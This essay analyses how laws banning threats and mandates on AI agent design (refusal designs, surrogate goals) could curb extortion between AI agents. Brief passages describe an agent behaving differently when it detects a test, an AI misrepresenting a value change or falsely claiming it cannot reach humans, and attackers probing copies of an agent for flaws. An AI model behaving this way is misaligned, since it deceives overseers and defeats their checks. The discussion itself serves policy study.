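A narrow ban on threats probably leaves more freedom than a design mandate. The ban restricts people who want to extort money, while the mandate limits what kind of agent people may use even if they haven't threatened anyone. But Forethought worries about lawful acts used as leverage, and a ban broad enough to stop those would also restrict people who never meant to extort anything.

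### What a broad ban restricts

Like a boycott, a strike meets the payoff definition of a threat. The employer loses output, the strikers lose pay, and the union would rather not carry it out. Yet the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights protects the right to strike, within the limits of national law. A broad ban on threats would need an exemption for agents that bargain for unions or organise boycotts, and other agents would try to disguise extortion as union bargaining or a boycott.

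Penalties for threats could make even lawful bargaining too risky. Suppose Dana's agent could gain her 3 by telling a supplier that she will buy elsewhere unless the price falls. With the running example's penalty of 60, a 5% chance that the enforcer mistakes this for extortion would cancel that gain on average. If the enforcer catches only one real threat in a hundred and therefore raises the penalty to 600, a 0.5% chance of a mistake is enough to cancel it. Because Dana bargains openly while Alice hides her threats, a penalty raised to make up for poor detection could fall mainly on honest bargainers.

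Better detection would allow lower penalties, but the enforcer might read agents' messages to achieve it. Article 17 of the United Nations' *International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights* (1966) protects people's correspondence from arbitrary or unlawful interference. *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (Bostrom and Shulman, 2023), a tentative list of principles, suggests a way to inspect private computers without leaking private information. A digital inspector with full access would report whether a crime was taking place and then discard its memories of the inspection. Its code could be public so that everyone could check how it worked.

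The enforcer may not need to read everyone's messages, because every threat has a recipient who could report it. Agents could keep sealed records of their negotiations, which the enforcer could open only at the recipient's request. Bob would then give up no privacy unless he complained, but any payments he preferred to keep quiet would stay hidden.

### Freedom of thought and freedom of action

Human rights law protects thought more strongly than action. Article 18 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights gives everyone freedom of thought, conscience and religion. According to *International Human Rights Standards*, a compilation by the US government commission USCIRF, states may limit how people act on their beliefs where this is necessary for purposes such as public safety or the rights of others. But they may not limit the beliefs themselves, even in a public emergency.

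*Freedom of thought* (2021), a report Shaheed wrote as the UN's expert on freedom of religion or belief, proposes four elements of the right to freedom of thought. Nobody may force people to reveal their thoughts, punish them for their thoughts, or alter their thoughts by impermissible means, and states should foster conditions in which people can think freely.

If AI agents had this right, a design mandate would be hard to reconcile with it. Inspectors would test how agents would respond to hypothetical threats, the enforcer would penalise dispositions that had harmed no one, and developers would have to alter agents whose dispositions did not comply. Under a ban, an agent could think about extortion without committing an offence.

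But the covenant derives its rights from "the inherent dignity of the human person". For now, a mandate restricts the freedom of developers and principals like Bob, much as a rule about brakes restricts carmakers and drivers. Future agents might have their own claim to freedom. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) proposes three tests of free will: whether a system acts intentionally, has alternatives open to it, and has causal control over what it does. *Artificial Persons* (2026) argues that even an AI system that isn't sentient exercises autonomy when it has ends that it can articulate, defend and revise on reasonable grounds.

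Bostrom and Shulman take the moral status of AI seriously, but they think the law may need to monitor and restrict what some AI systems think, because an AI might create conscious beings within its own mind and abuse them. A critical reply, *Comment on “Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society”*, calls parts of their list "too anthropomorphic" and doubts that the basic categories of human rights declarations fit digital minds. The same doubt applies to using Article 18 against a mandate.

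A more practical reply is that developers choose an AI's dispositions whatever the law requires. Anthropic, for example, trains Claude using *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out the values the company wants Claude to have. Bostrom and Shulman think designing AI systems with specific motivations is not generally wrong, though particular ways of doing it may be. *Principles for Responsible AI Consciousness Research* (2025) adds that training is part of how a system comes to exist, so it doesn't clearly alter an existing mind and may be more like educating a child.

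The comparison with children supports developers more than it supports the enforcer. Article 18 protects parents' liberty to bring up their children according to their own convictions. The UN committee that monitors the covenant accepts the teaching of a particular religion in public schools only if families are offered an exemption or an alternative. A law requiring a disposition in every agent would be like a compulsory lesson with no exemptions.

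Developers also have a commercial interest in the values they give agents. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) warns that commercial pressure could lead them to train AI systems to express a preference for servitude, or to deny being sentient whether or not they are. Since developers already choose a new agent's values, a mandate wouldn't take that choice from the agent. It would move some of the developers' power over agents' values to a single authority, which is a good reason to keep the mandate narrow but not to rule it out.

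This reply covers only agents that nobody has built yet. Adding a surrogate goal to an agent already in use would change an existing mind, and if that agent had moral status, the change should probably require its consent. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that an earlier saved version of a mind could observe the effects of a change and then approve or veto it. They warn that consent is a poor safeguard if designers have built the mind to give it. A digital copy of a human brain would have the strongest case for refusing, since Shaheed lists direct changes to brain function without informed consent as a possible violation of freedom of thought.

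### What each design costs its bearer

If Alice threatens Bob despite a rule that agents must never concede, his agent has to accept a loss of 100 rather than concede 10. The rule must also bind Bob himself, or Alice will threaten him instead. It therefore restricts what victims may do as well as how developers build agents. Like Schelling's imagined law against paying ransom, it would forbid people to concede when they most want to.

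Allowing some concessions would restore less of Bob's freedom than it seems to. Suppose the law let his agent concede to one demand in seven, just below the break-even rate. Bob would want to save those concessions for the worst threats. But if Alice knew this, she would make only the worst threats, and the agent would always give in. The agent therefore has to concede at random, so Bob still can't choose when to give in.

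A surrogate goal leaves Bob and his agent free to pay or refuse as before, but it gives the agent a value that it didn't choose. If the agent is only a tool, this matters little, since the new goal should leave its behaviour mostly unchanged. If the agent has interests of its own, the surrogate goal moves some of the harm from Bob to the agent. In the running example, four in ten threats end with Alice burning money, which the agent minds as much as it would mind damage to Bob's property. The agent is no worse off than if Alice had attacked the property, but only Bob benefits from the surrogate goal.

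The agent must also be unable to abandon the surrogate goal, because otherwise it might delete the goal to stop people from exploiting it. This would limit the agent's autonomy as *Artificial Persons* describes it, which includes revising one's ends. DiGiovanni's version avoids this problem by changing only the bargaining policy. But the agent then sometimes has to make payments it sees no point in, as a person may have to obey a law they think is pointless.

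Renegotiation programs take away less freedom. An agent keeps its default strategy and gains a way to avoid some bad outcomes, but it must let other agents read enough of its code to trust the arrangement.

### Three grades of mandate

Regulators face a similar choice in other fields. *Performance-Based Regulation* (Coglianese, Nash and Olmstead, 2004) summarises a workshop of US officials and researchers on the difference between design standards, which specify how to comply, and performance standards, which specify a result. Performance standards can be strict or loose. A rule that plants beside a railway must not become a fire hazard leaves the railway more discretion than a rule that they must stay at least three feet from the track.

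An enforcer could write a mandate to resist threats as either kind of standard, or could require developers only to disclose how their agents respond to threats.

| Grade of mandate | Example | What the developer may still choose |
|---|---|---|
| Prescribed architecture | Every agent must use the three-step program that redirects threats to burnt money | Little about how the agent handles threats |
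| Performance threshold | In tests, the agent must concede to fewer than 1 in 25 demands of 48 | Any method that passes |
| Duty to disclose | The developer must publish how often the agent concedes to stated kinds of threat | Any response, including always paying |

**Prescribed architecture.** According to Coglianese and colleagues, a design standard may be preferable when the risk is high and existing technology works well. Threats against powerful agents could be high-risk, but nobody has shown that surrogate goals work well against a real threatener. A developer could also comply with a prescriptive rule without anyone knowing whether the rule works. Its agent could contain the required program and still give in to a threat that the program missed.

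**Performance threshold.** A performance standard lets developers find the cheapest way to comply and adopt better methods without waiting for a new law. But its wording can determine which designs pass. A limit on concessions rules out an ordinary surrogate goal, which is designed to let the agent concede six times in ten. A limit on the harm from threats that are carried out would instead rule out refusal designs. Coglianese and colleagues cite Stephen Breyer's observation that regulators sometimes write performance standards that only one machine design can meet. An enforcer that wanted to leave developers a choice could let an agent qualify by meeting either limit.

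Performance standards work best when regulators can measure actual results, such as the smoke leaving a chimney. For rare disasters they have to rely on predictions, and one workshop participant worried about "legitimate self-delusion" among firms that interpret their own models too favourably. Firms can also cheat, as Volkswagen did when it programmed diesel cars to reduce their emissions when they detected a test. Nimonik's *The Mirage of Performance Based Regulations*, a company blog post, describes a 2017 paper in which Coglianese and Nash use this scandal to explain how performance standards can backfire. An AI agent that recognises tests could similarly obey a limit on concessions only while being tested, even if nobody had programmed it to.

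Small developers might prefer a prescribed design to the expense of working out how to meet a threshold. An equivalency clause could help them without restricting everyone else. The law would prescribe one design but let developers use another if they could show comparable results. Some rules already combine a prescribed design with a threshold. The US Federal Railroad Administration requires passenger cars to have sections that absorb some of the impact of a crash, and also sets how much those sections must absorb in tests.

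**Duty to disclose.** Disclosure could prevent a lot of harm without requiring any agent to change its policy. Suppose that, of 100 possible targets, 60 would always pay Alice and 40 would always refuse. If she can't tell them apart, she threatens them all. She collects 600 and spends 80 on carrying out threats against the 40 who refuse, who lose 4,000 in total. If she knows each agent's policy, she threatens only the 60 who pay. She still collects 600, but she has no threats to carry out.

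Disclosure doesn't help the 60 who pay, and it may attract other threateners to them. It gives them a reason to switch to a refusal design, if they can accept the risk. But it also gives their developers a reason to lie, so the enforcer would still have to test some agents. Anthropic's constitution is a voluntary form of disclosure, but it describes the company's intentions, and Anthropic acknowledges that Claude's behaviour might not always match them. To be useful, a disclosure rule would have to require developers to report measured concession rates.

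Even a disclosure requirement would violate agents' right to keep their thoughts private, if they had one. For people, it is probably no more restrictive than a narrow ban on threats. Requiring a particular architecture is much more restrictive than either, and a performance threshold that accepts several designs falls in between. Such a threshold could leave unions and honest bargainers freer than a broad ban would, because they would face no penalty for their demands. However, an agent that mistook a strike for extortion might refuse to negotiate.

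The regulatory literature provides little evidence on how well these kinds of rules work. Several people at the workshop thought performance standards were better in the vast majority of cases, but Coglianese and colleagues searched for a systematic empirical comparison and found none.

### One design, one flaw

A compulsory architecture would also give every agent the same weaknesses. Bostrom and Shulman point out that attackers could experiment on an exact copy of a digital mind, find a psychological vulnerability, and exploit it in every other copy.

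An attack that would otherwise lose money can become profitable when many agents share a design. Suppose it would cost Alice 500 to find a wording for a threat that makes one design of agent give in, and that she could then take 10 from each of its users. If 1,000 agents are divided equally among 100 designs, she gets only 100 from a successful search, but if they all share one design, she gets 10,000.

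Sharing a design makes it more likely that every agent fails, even if the average number of failures stays the same. Suppose every design has a 5% chance of a disastrous hidden flaw. On average, 50 of the 1,000 agents will have one, however many designs there are. If all the agents share one design, there is a 5% chance that all 1,000 will fail. If they are split among 100 designs whose flaws are independent, almost certainly fewer than a fifth will fail. A society that could recover from some failures but not from a total one should prefer variety. In practice the flaws might not be independent, because many developers could build their agents on the same few models.

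Uniformity also has advantages. Threateners can more easily believe that an agent has a surrogate goal when all agents have the same one, and agents that share a definition of unfair demands are less likely to mistake each other for bullies. Agents can share these conventions without running the same code. For example, an enforcer could make burnt money the standard surrogate goal and let developers decide how their agents recognise threats against it. But a shared definition of a threat could be wrong, and every agent would then make the same mistake.

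### Rules that shut out better ones

A sensible safety rule can prevent an agent from adopting a better defence later. DiGiovanni imagines developers who haven't thought much about surrogate goals. To keep their AI from becoming misaligned, they forbid it to change its values without human approval. If a war between AI systems killed everyone, no human would be left to approve a surrogate goal, so the surviving AI couldn't adopt one to limit the damage from later threats.

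DiGiovanni proposes an exception for surrogate goals when the AI can't consult any humans, and thinks this would add very little risk of misalignment. That seems right if developers define the exception tightly, but an AI that wanted to change its values for other reasons might call the new value a surrogate goal or claim it couldn't reach anyone. Developers could avoid part of this problem by letting the AI change how it responds to surrogate threats while still forbidding it to change its values.

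A refusal mandate could block safe Pareto improvements even more directly. If the law forbade Bob's agent ever to pay a threatener, it would also prohibit the fallback in DiGiovanni and colleagues' renegotiation scheme, in which Bob pays Alice 10 instead of losing 100. An exception for renegotiation would preserve this option but weaken deterrence.

Early rules can be hard to replace even when everyone can see their faults. The workshop participants blamed regulators' attachment to familiar methods, the difficulty of measuring performance, and existing laws written around particular designs. One said that adding performance standards to an existing system was like changing a skyscraper's design after it was built. Some thought that switching fully to performance standards could take a generation. AI developers, by contrast, may replace a leading model within months.

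Bostrom and Shulman advise against making many specific permanent choices early, especially ones that could remove the will to reverse them. This suggests that a mandate should have an expiry date and ban training agents to resist later changes to the required disposition. DiGiovanni cautions that trying to keep options open could itself have serious side effects. A refusal design that might expire next year could also deter threats less than a permanent one.

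A ban on threats is easier to undo than a requirement that agents resist them. If the enforcer repeals the ban, people can make the newly legal demands the next day, but an agent trained to refuse will keep refusing until somebody retrains or replaces it.

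## Whether the two rules must be combined

If an agent that refuses threats protects Bob, he has a reason to buy one without any law, and a mandate would restrict him unnecessarily. The argument for a mandate therefore depends on how his choice affects other people. When his agent refuses Alice's threat, she may give up extortion, which helps everyone she would have threatened next, or she may move on to Carol, whose agent pays. Bob has no reason to consider either effect.

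### Why people may choose the wrong amount of resistance

Economists have studied the same problem in burglary. *Individual Precautions to Prevent Theft* (Shavell 1991) models households deciding how much to spend on protecting their property in a world without police. A burglar can see iron window bars from the street, so they may send him to another house. He can't see a safe, so it only reduces what he takes once he is inside. If every household buys a safe, burglary pays less everywhere and burglars do less of it. No single household counts this benefit, because its own safe hardly changes what burglars expect to find.

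| Who chooses the precautions | Benefits they take into account |
|---|---|
| One household, hidden precautions | Burglars who break in take less |
| One household, visible precautions | Burglars who break in take less, and some go elsewhere |
| All households together | Burglars who break in take less, and there are fewer burglaries |
| Someone who also counts the burglars' interests | There are fewer burglaries |

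The last row leaves out the smaller hauls because Shavell treats stolen goods as a transfer from one person to another. Society loses only what households spend on precautions and the effort that burglars put into stealing. Let p(x) be the chance of a burglary when every household spends x, and L(x) the amount a burglar takes. The best level of spending for society satisfies

−p′(x) · L(x) = 1,

which means that the last dollar each household spends prevents a dollar's worth of burglary. A household with hidden precautions stops instead where −p(x) · L′(x) = 1, when its last dollar reduces its own expected loss by a dollar through smaller hauls. Either rule can lead to more spending than the other, so households may protect themselves too little or too much. Shavell suggests subsidising precautions in the first case and taxing them in the second. Hotte and Van Ypersele, in *Individual Protection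 Against Property Crime*, reach a sharper result for visible protection, which always harms other people in their model.

Refusing threats creates a similar problem. Suppose that some agents concede to six threats in ten and stubborn agents concede to one in ten, and that Alice can't tell them apart. Once about 87% of agents are stubborn, the average concession rate falls below one in six, so she stops threatening anyone. Until then, Bob loses an average of 91 per threat with a stubborn agent and 46 with the other kind, so he won't choose a stubborn one. If Alice can see which agents are stubborn, Bob will choose one, and she will concentrate on people who haven't. Hidden refusal would therefore have to be compulsory, while visible refusal could spread without a law but might shift threats onto other people.

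How much Bob's refusal harms others depends on how many threats Alice can make. She will redirect a threat from Bob to someone else only if something limits how many threats she can make, such as the assets she must put at stake to make each one believable. A burglar who skips one house has time to rob another, but a software agent may already be threatening everyone worth threatening. In that case, Bob's refusal removes a target without putting anyone else in danger.

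Surrogate goals have much weaker spillovers, because Alice's expected gain from threatening Bob stays at 5.2. With a cost ratio of 2, her expected gain rises to 5.6, so Bob might even draw threats away from Carol. That would be good for everyone except Bob, because threats against him are harmless when carried out but still cost him money when his agent concedes. The main reason to make surrogate goals compulsory is still that threateners would find a universal one easier to believe in.

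### Evidence from car theft

Nobody has measured these effects for threats against AI agents. Car theft is a rough analogy, because the law punishes thieves and owners can also make their cars harder to steal or easier to recover.

Ayres and Levitt (1998), in *Measuring Positive Externalities from Unobservable Victim Precaution*, studied Lojack, a radio transmitter hidden in a car. When the owner reports a theft, the police switch the transmitter on remotely and follow its signal. Thieves can't see which cars have one, so buying one doesn't make the buyer's own car less likely to be stolen. If thefts fall, all car owners benefit.

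Lojack reached Massachusetts in 1986 and other markets later, so Ayres and Levitt could compare cities before and after it arrived. They found a sharp fall in car theft and little change in other crimes. According to NBER's summary of the study, *Lojack Benefits All Car Owners in its Area* (1997), every three devices in a central city prevented about one theft a year. Buyers received less than a tenth of the total benefit, so many fewer people bought one than would have been best for society. In high-crime areas, one more Lojack may have been worth up to fifteen times its cost.

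A few transmitters can have a large effect because professional thieves steal many cars. *Lojack*, a set of lecture slides on the study, gives the example of a workshop that strips 50 stolen cars a year for parts. If 3% of cars have a transmitter, the chance that at least one of the 50 has one is 1 − 0.97⁵⁰, or 78%. That car can lead the police to the workshop. In Los Angeles, the transmitters helped the police break up 53 such workshops.

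The same device had a different effect in Mexico, where thieves knew which cars had it. From 2001, Ford installed Lojack in certain new models in four states, and its dealers advertised this. Gonzalez-Navarro (2013), in *Deterrence and Geographical Externalities in Auto Theft*, estimates that thefts of the protected cars fell by 48%, or 119 a year. But thefts of the same models rose by 22 a year in states without the system, which cancelled 18% of the reduction. In the nearest of those states, the risk of theft for these models more than doubled. He finds no clear evidence that thieves switched to other models.

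The European Union has required a different device, the engine immobiliser, in all new cars sold there since October 1998. It stops thieves from starting a car by hot-wiring it. According to *The engine immobiliser* (van Ours and Vollaard, 2016), the device reduced car theft by 40%, even after accounting for thieves who switched to cars without it. Preventing one theft took 34 immobilisers at 50 euros each, or 1,700 euros.

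In an earlier version of the study, *The Engine Immobilizer* (2013), Van Ours and Vollaard followed thefts of 24 car models in the Netherlands from 1995 to 2008. Manufacturers made the immobiliser standard in different models in different years, so the researchers could separate its effect from the effects of a car's age and the general trend in theft. They report that the device lowered the risk of theft by 72% relative to cars without it, and that 26 points of this gap came from thieves turning to older cars. These figures are coefficients on the logarithm of the theft rate, so in ordinary percentages the gap is about 51%, and the risk to older cars rose by about 30%.

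The immobiliser gave the least protection to the cars that thieves wanted most. The same coefficients imply that thefts fell by about half for small, cheap models and by about 15% for executive cars. The estimate for executive cars is so imprecise that the true effect could be zero. Amateurs looking for a joyride gave up more readily than professionals. After about ten years, professionals learned to reprogram a car's electronics and start it without the original key.

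Van Ours and Vollaard found little sign that immobilisers protected other people's cars. They justified the law mainly on the grounds that people tend to take too few precautions against rare losses. Bob might likewise neglect to protect himself against an extortionist he has never met. Simon Field, a researcher at Britain's Home Office, gave another reason for compulsory car security, that insurers and taxpayers bear most of the cost of theft. If an insurer reimbursed Bob for ransoms, he would have less reason to pay for an agent that refused them.

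Compulsory protection doesn't always endanger the neighbours. The Netherlands has required burglary-proof windows and doors in new homes since 1999. Van Ours and Vollaard, in *Does Regulation of Built-in Security Reduce Crime?*, found that the rule cut burglaries in new homes by 26%, and that burglars seemed to avoid the older homes next door too.

The most important difference between cars and threats is that a determined thief who can't start a car walks away, while a determined threatener whose target refuses may destroy something worth ten times the demand. An immobiliser also works on a thief who has never heard of it, while a refusal design deters only threateners who know about it. And the protection may not last ten years when attackers can test millions of messages on a copy of an agent. Car theft was illegal throughout all these studies, so they show what resistant design can add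 to a ban, but not how well it would work without one.

### Cases that one rule misses

A ban and a mandate fail against different threateners and protect different targets.

| Case | Ban on threats | Refusal design | Surrogate goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| The threatener is beyond the enforcer's reach | No effect | Deters a threatener who knows about it and wants to avoid losses | Reduces the harm, but extortion continues |
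| The threatener ignores incentives | Doesn't deter it, though the enforcer may be able to shut it down | Increases the target's losses | Reduces the harm only if the threatener uses surrogate threats |
| The target is a person or an old system | Protects it | Doesn't protect it, and may send more threats its way | Doesn't protect it |
| The hostage is a third party | Applies as usual | The hostage suffers when the agent refuses | Protects the hostage if the surrogate stands in for harm to them |
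| Only some agents comply with the mandate | Protects everyone | May endanger the rest | Threateners may not expect it |

**Hostages.** Alice might threaten to destroy Carol's property unless Bob's agent pays. Kidnapping also targets a third party, as do the threats to mistreat animals in Forethought's example. A law requiring Bob's agent to refuse would put Carol at risk even though she never chose the agent. It might also protect her, because there is less reason to threaten her if nobody will pay. Vannini, Detotto and Mccannon (2019), in *Ransom Kidnapping*, similarly find that limiting a family's ability to pay makes kidnapping less common but may lead to more deaths and longer captivity.

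A surrogate goal works better in these cases. If Bob's agent treats burnt money as seriously as harm to Carol, Alice can burn her own money instead of hurting Carol. The surrogate must cover every person or animal whose suffering could make the agent pay, which might be a long list.

The order of the two rules matters because a mandate could shift threats onto people who still have old agents. Suppose Alice can make ten threats a month and has 100 equally promising targets, so each can expect a threat about every ten months. Once 80 of them visibly refuse, the other 20 can expect one every two months, because Alice still makes ten threats a month. This is the worst case, and displacement in the car studies was much smaller. If the ban is working before the mandate begins, it protects people who haven't yet replaced their old agents.

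Cars also show how long a transition can take. About twenty years after immobilisers came onto the market, almost 90% of Dutch cars had one. Developers replace AI agents much faster than owners replace cars, but threateners might turn instead to people, whom developers can't replace.

### How a mandate lowers the penalty needed

With no mandate, agents in the running example concede six times in ten, and the expected penalty has to exceed 5.2 to deter Alice. If a mandate halves the concession rate to 0.3, her expected gain before any penalty is

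0.3 × 10 − 0.7 × 2 = 1.6,

so the expected penalty only has to exceed 1.6. With a one-in-ten chance of punishment, the necessary fine falls from 52 to 16.

The chance of punishment should also rise, because more refusals lead to more destruction that the enforcer can see. If agents concede to 30% of threats, and the enforcer again punishes 2% of threats that end in quiet payment and 22% of those that end in destruction, it punishes 16% of all threats. The fine then only has to exceed 10.

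| How often agents concede | Alice's expected gain before any penalty | Chance of punishment | Fine needed to deter her | Bob's expected loss if she threatens anyway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 times in 10 | 5.2 | 10% | 52 | 46 |
| 3 times in 10 | 1.6 | 16% | 10 | 73 |
| 1 time in 10 | −0.8 | 20% | None | 91 |

An enforcer could collect a fine just above 10 even from a threatener who owned only 30. Without the mandate, that threatener couldn't pay a fine large enough to deter them. But the mandate in the middle row would do harm by itself. Alice still makes a profit of 1.6 when Bob concedes three times in ten, so without a ban she would keep making threats, and Bob would lose 73 each time instead of 46.

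The ban helps the refusal design in return. Once Alice faces an expected penalty sF, she breaks even when the agent concedes at a rate of

q = (C + sF) / (R + C).

With no penalty, this is one in six. An expected penalty of 2 raises it to one in three, even though that penalty is far too small to deter her by itself. Bob's expected loss if deterrence fails then falls from 85 to 70, so a weak ban can make a refusal design less dangerous to its owner.

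Design and law could also be combined on the model of Lojack. Developers could build some agents to report every threat to the enforcer without revealing which agents do so. If each report led to a fine of 60, Alice would stop once about 9% of her targets were secret reporters, since 0.09 × 60 is more than 5.2. Secret refusal deterred her only when 87% of agents practised it. Far fewer reporters are needed because she loses 60 when a target reports her but only 2 when a target refuses. This design works only if there is a ban and an enforcer to receive the reports, and it would give targets less privacy than sealed records that only they could open.

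### When the rules work against each other

A ban can discourage the surrogate threats that a mandate is meant to attract. Suppose the enforcer fines both kinds of threat 40. Alice's surrogate threat, to burn money, has to be explicit, because Bob's agent might not recognise a hint. Her default threat, against his property, can be a hint. The enforcer might therefore punish 12% of surrogate threats and 10% of default threats. Her expected gain is then 5.6 − 4.8 = 0.8 from a surrogate threat, even with a cost ratio of 2, and 5.2 − 4 = 1.2 from a default threat, so she threatens his property.

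Allowing surrogate threats creates the opposite problem, because adding a surrogate goal to a ban that already works can make the goal's owner worse off. A narrow ban on threats of unlawful harm would allow surrogate threats automatically, since people may burn their own money. Under the ban, a one-in-ten chance of a 60 fine was enough to stop Alice. If the enforcer also required agents to have surrogate goals, she could make a lawful threat instead and gain 5.2 each time. Bob, who had been losing nothing, would lose 6 per threat.

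It can also make extortion harder to detect. Burning 2 leaves no ruined warehouse for investigators to find, and a target who has suffered no real harm has less reason to complain. If the enforcer punished only 2% of surrogate threats, a fine would have to exceed 260 to deter them.

### Graded penalties

The enforcer could instead punish both kinds of threat, but threats of real harm more heavily. Nobody appears to have proposed this for AI agents, so the argument for it rests on the running example and on evidence about human criminals.

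Suppose the expected penalty is 6 for a surrogate threat and 9 for a default threat. Before the penalty, Alice expects to gain 5.2 from either threat, less than both penalties, so she makes neither. Erin, another threatener, demands 20 under the same conditions and expects to gain 11.2. After the penalty, she gains 5.2 from a surrogate threat and 2.2 from a default threat. The scale therefore doesn't deter her, but it limits the damage she does by leading her to choose the surrogate threat, which is harmless.

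For this to work, the expected penalties must differ, so the enforcer must adjust the fines for how often it catches each kind of threat. The threatener must also be able to pay the higher fine. With a one-in-ten chance of punishment, the fines would be 60 and 90. Someone who owned only 60 would lose the same amount either way and have no legal reason to prefer the surrogate. A mandate that also lowered the concession rate would help, because the fines could then be smaller, leaving more room for a gap between them.

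Carrying out a threat of real harm should add to the penalty. Otherwise, a threatener who already faces the maximum has nothing more to lose by following through. *Evidence of marginal deterrence* (Detotto, McCannon and Vannini, 2015) found this pattern in Italian kidnappings between 1960 and 2012. After Italy raised the penalty for kidnapping, which narrowed the gap between that penalty and the one for murder, more kidnappings ended in death. The trend reversed when Italy later increased the penalty for murder. Research on US prison inmates by Rosario Crino and co-authors likewise links punishments that rise more steeply with the severity of the crime to less severe crimes.

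No penalty, however large, can stop an AI agent from carrying out a threat it has irrevocably committed to. The penalty can only affect the agent's choice of commitment beforehand, perhaps by making it prefer one it can cancel. That would help the enforcer, since targets are less likely to believe a threat that the threatener can cancel.

The scale would still leave Erin with a profit and Bob with less money. It would also require the enforcer to treat some extortion as a minor offence, which people might see as permission. That view would be reasonable if the lower penalty were below 5.2, because Alice could then pay it and still profit.

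### Which combinations are necessary

A ban on threats can work without requiring agents to resist them if the enforcer can catch and punish threateners. Without a ban, a strict refusal design can still deter threateners who know about it and respond to losses, but it protects only the agents that have it. A society that relies on refusal designs will therefore still need a ban as long as threateners can target humans instead.

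A weaker refusal design needs a ban, because without one it leaves threats profitable and makes them more destructive. The fallback that DiGiovanni and colleagues propose for renegotiation programs also needs a ban, because it doesn't let Bob's agent make threats unprofitable by refusing them.

A surrogate goal can prevent destruction without a ban if threateners believe in it, but protecting Bob's money also requires a penalty or a refusal design. Oesterheld and colleagues note that surrogate goals, unlike a commitment never to give in, don't harm the threatener. That could matter when an enforcer needs the consent of powerful agents that expect to make threats themselves. They would have reason to oppose a ban or a refusal mandate, since either would cost them income, but much less reason to oppose a rule that only made their threats harmless.
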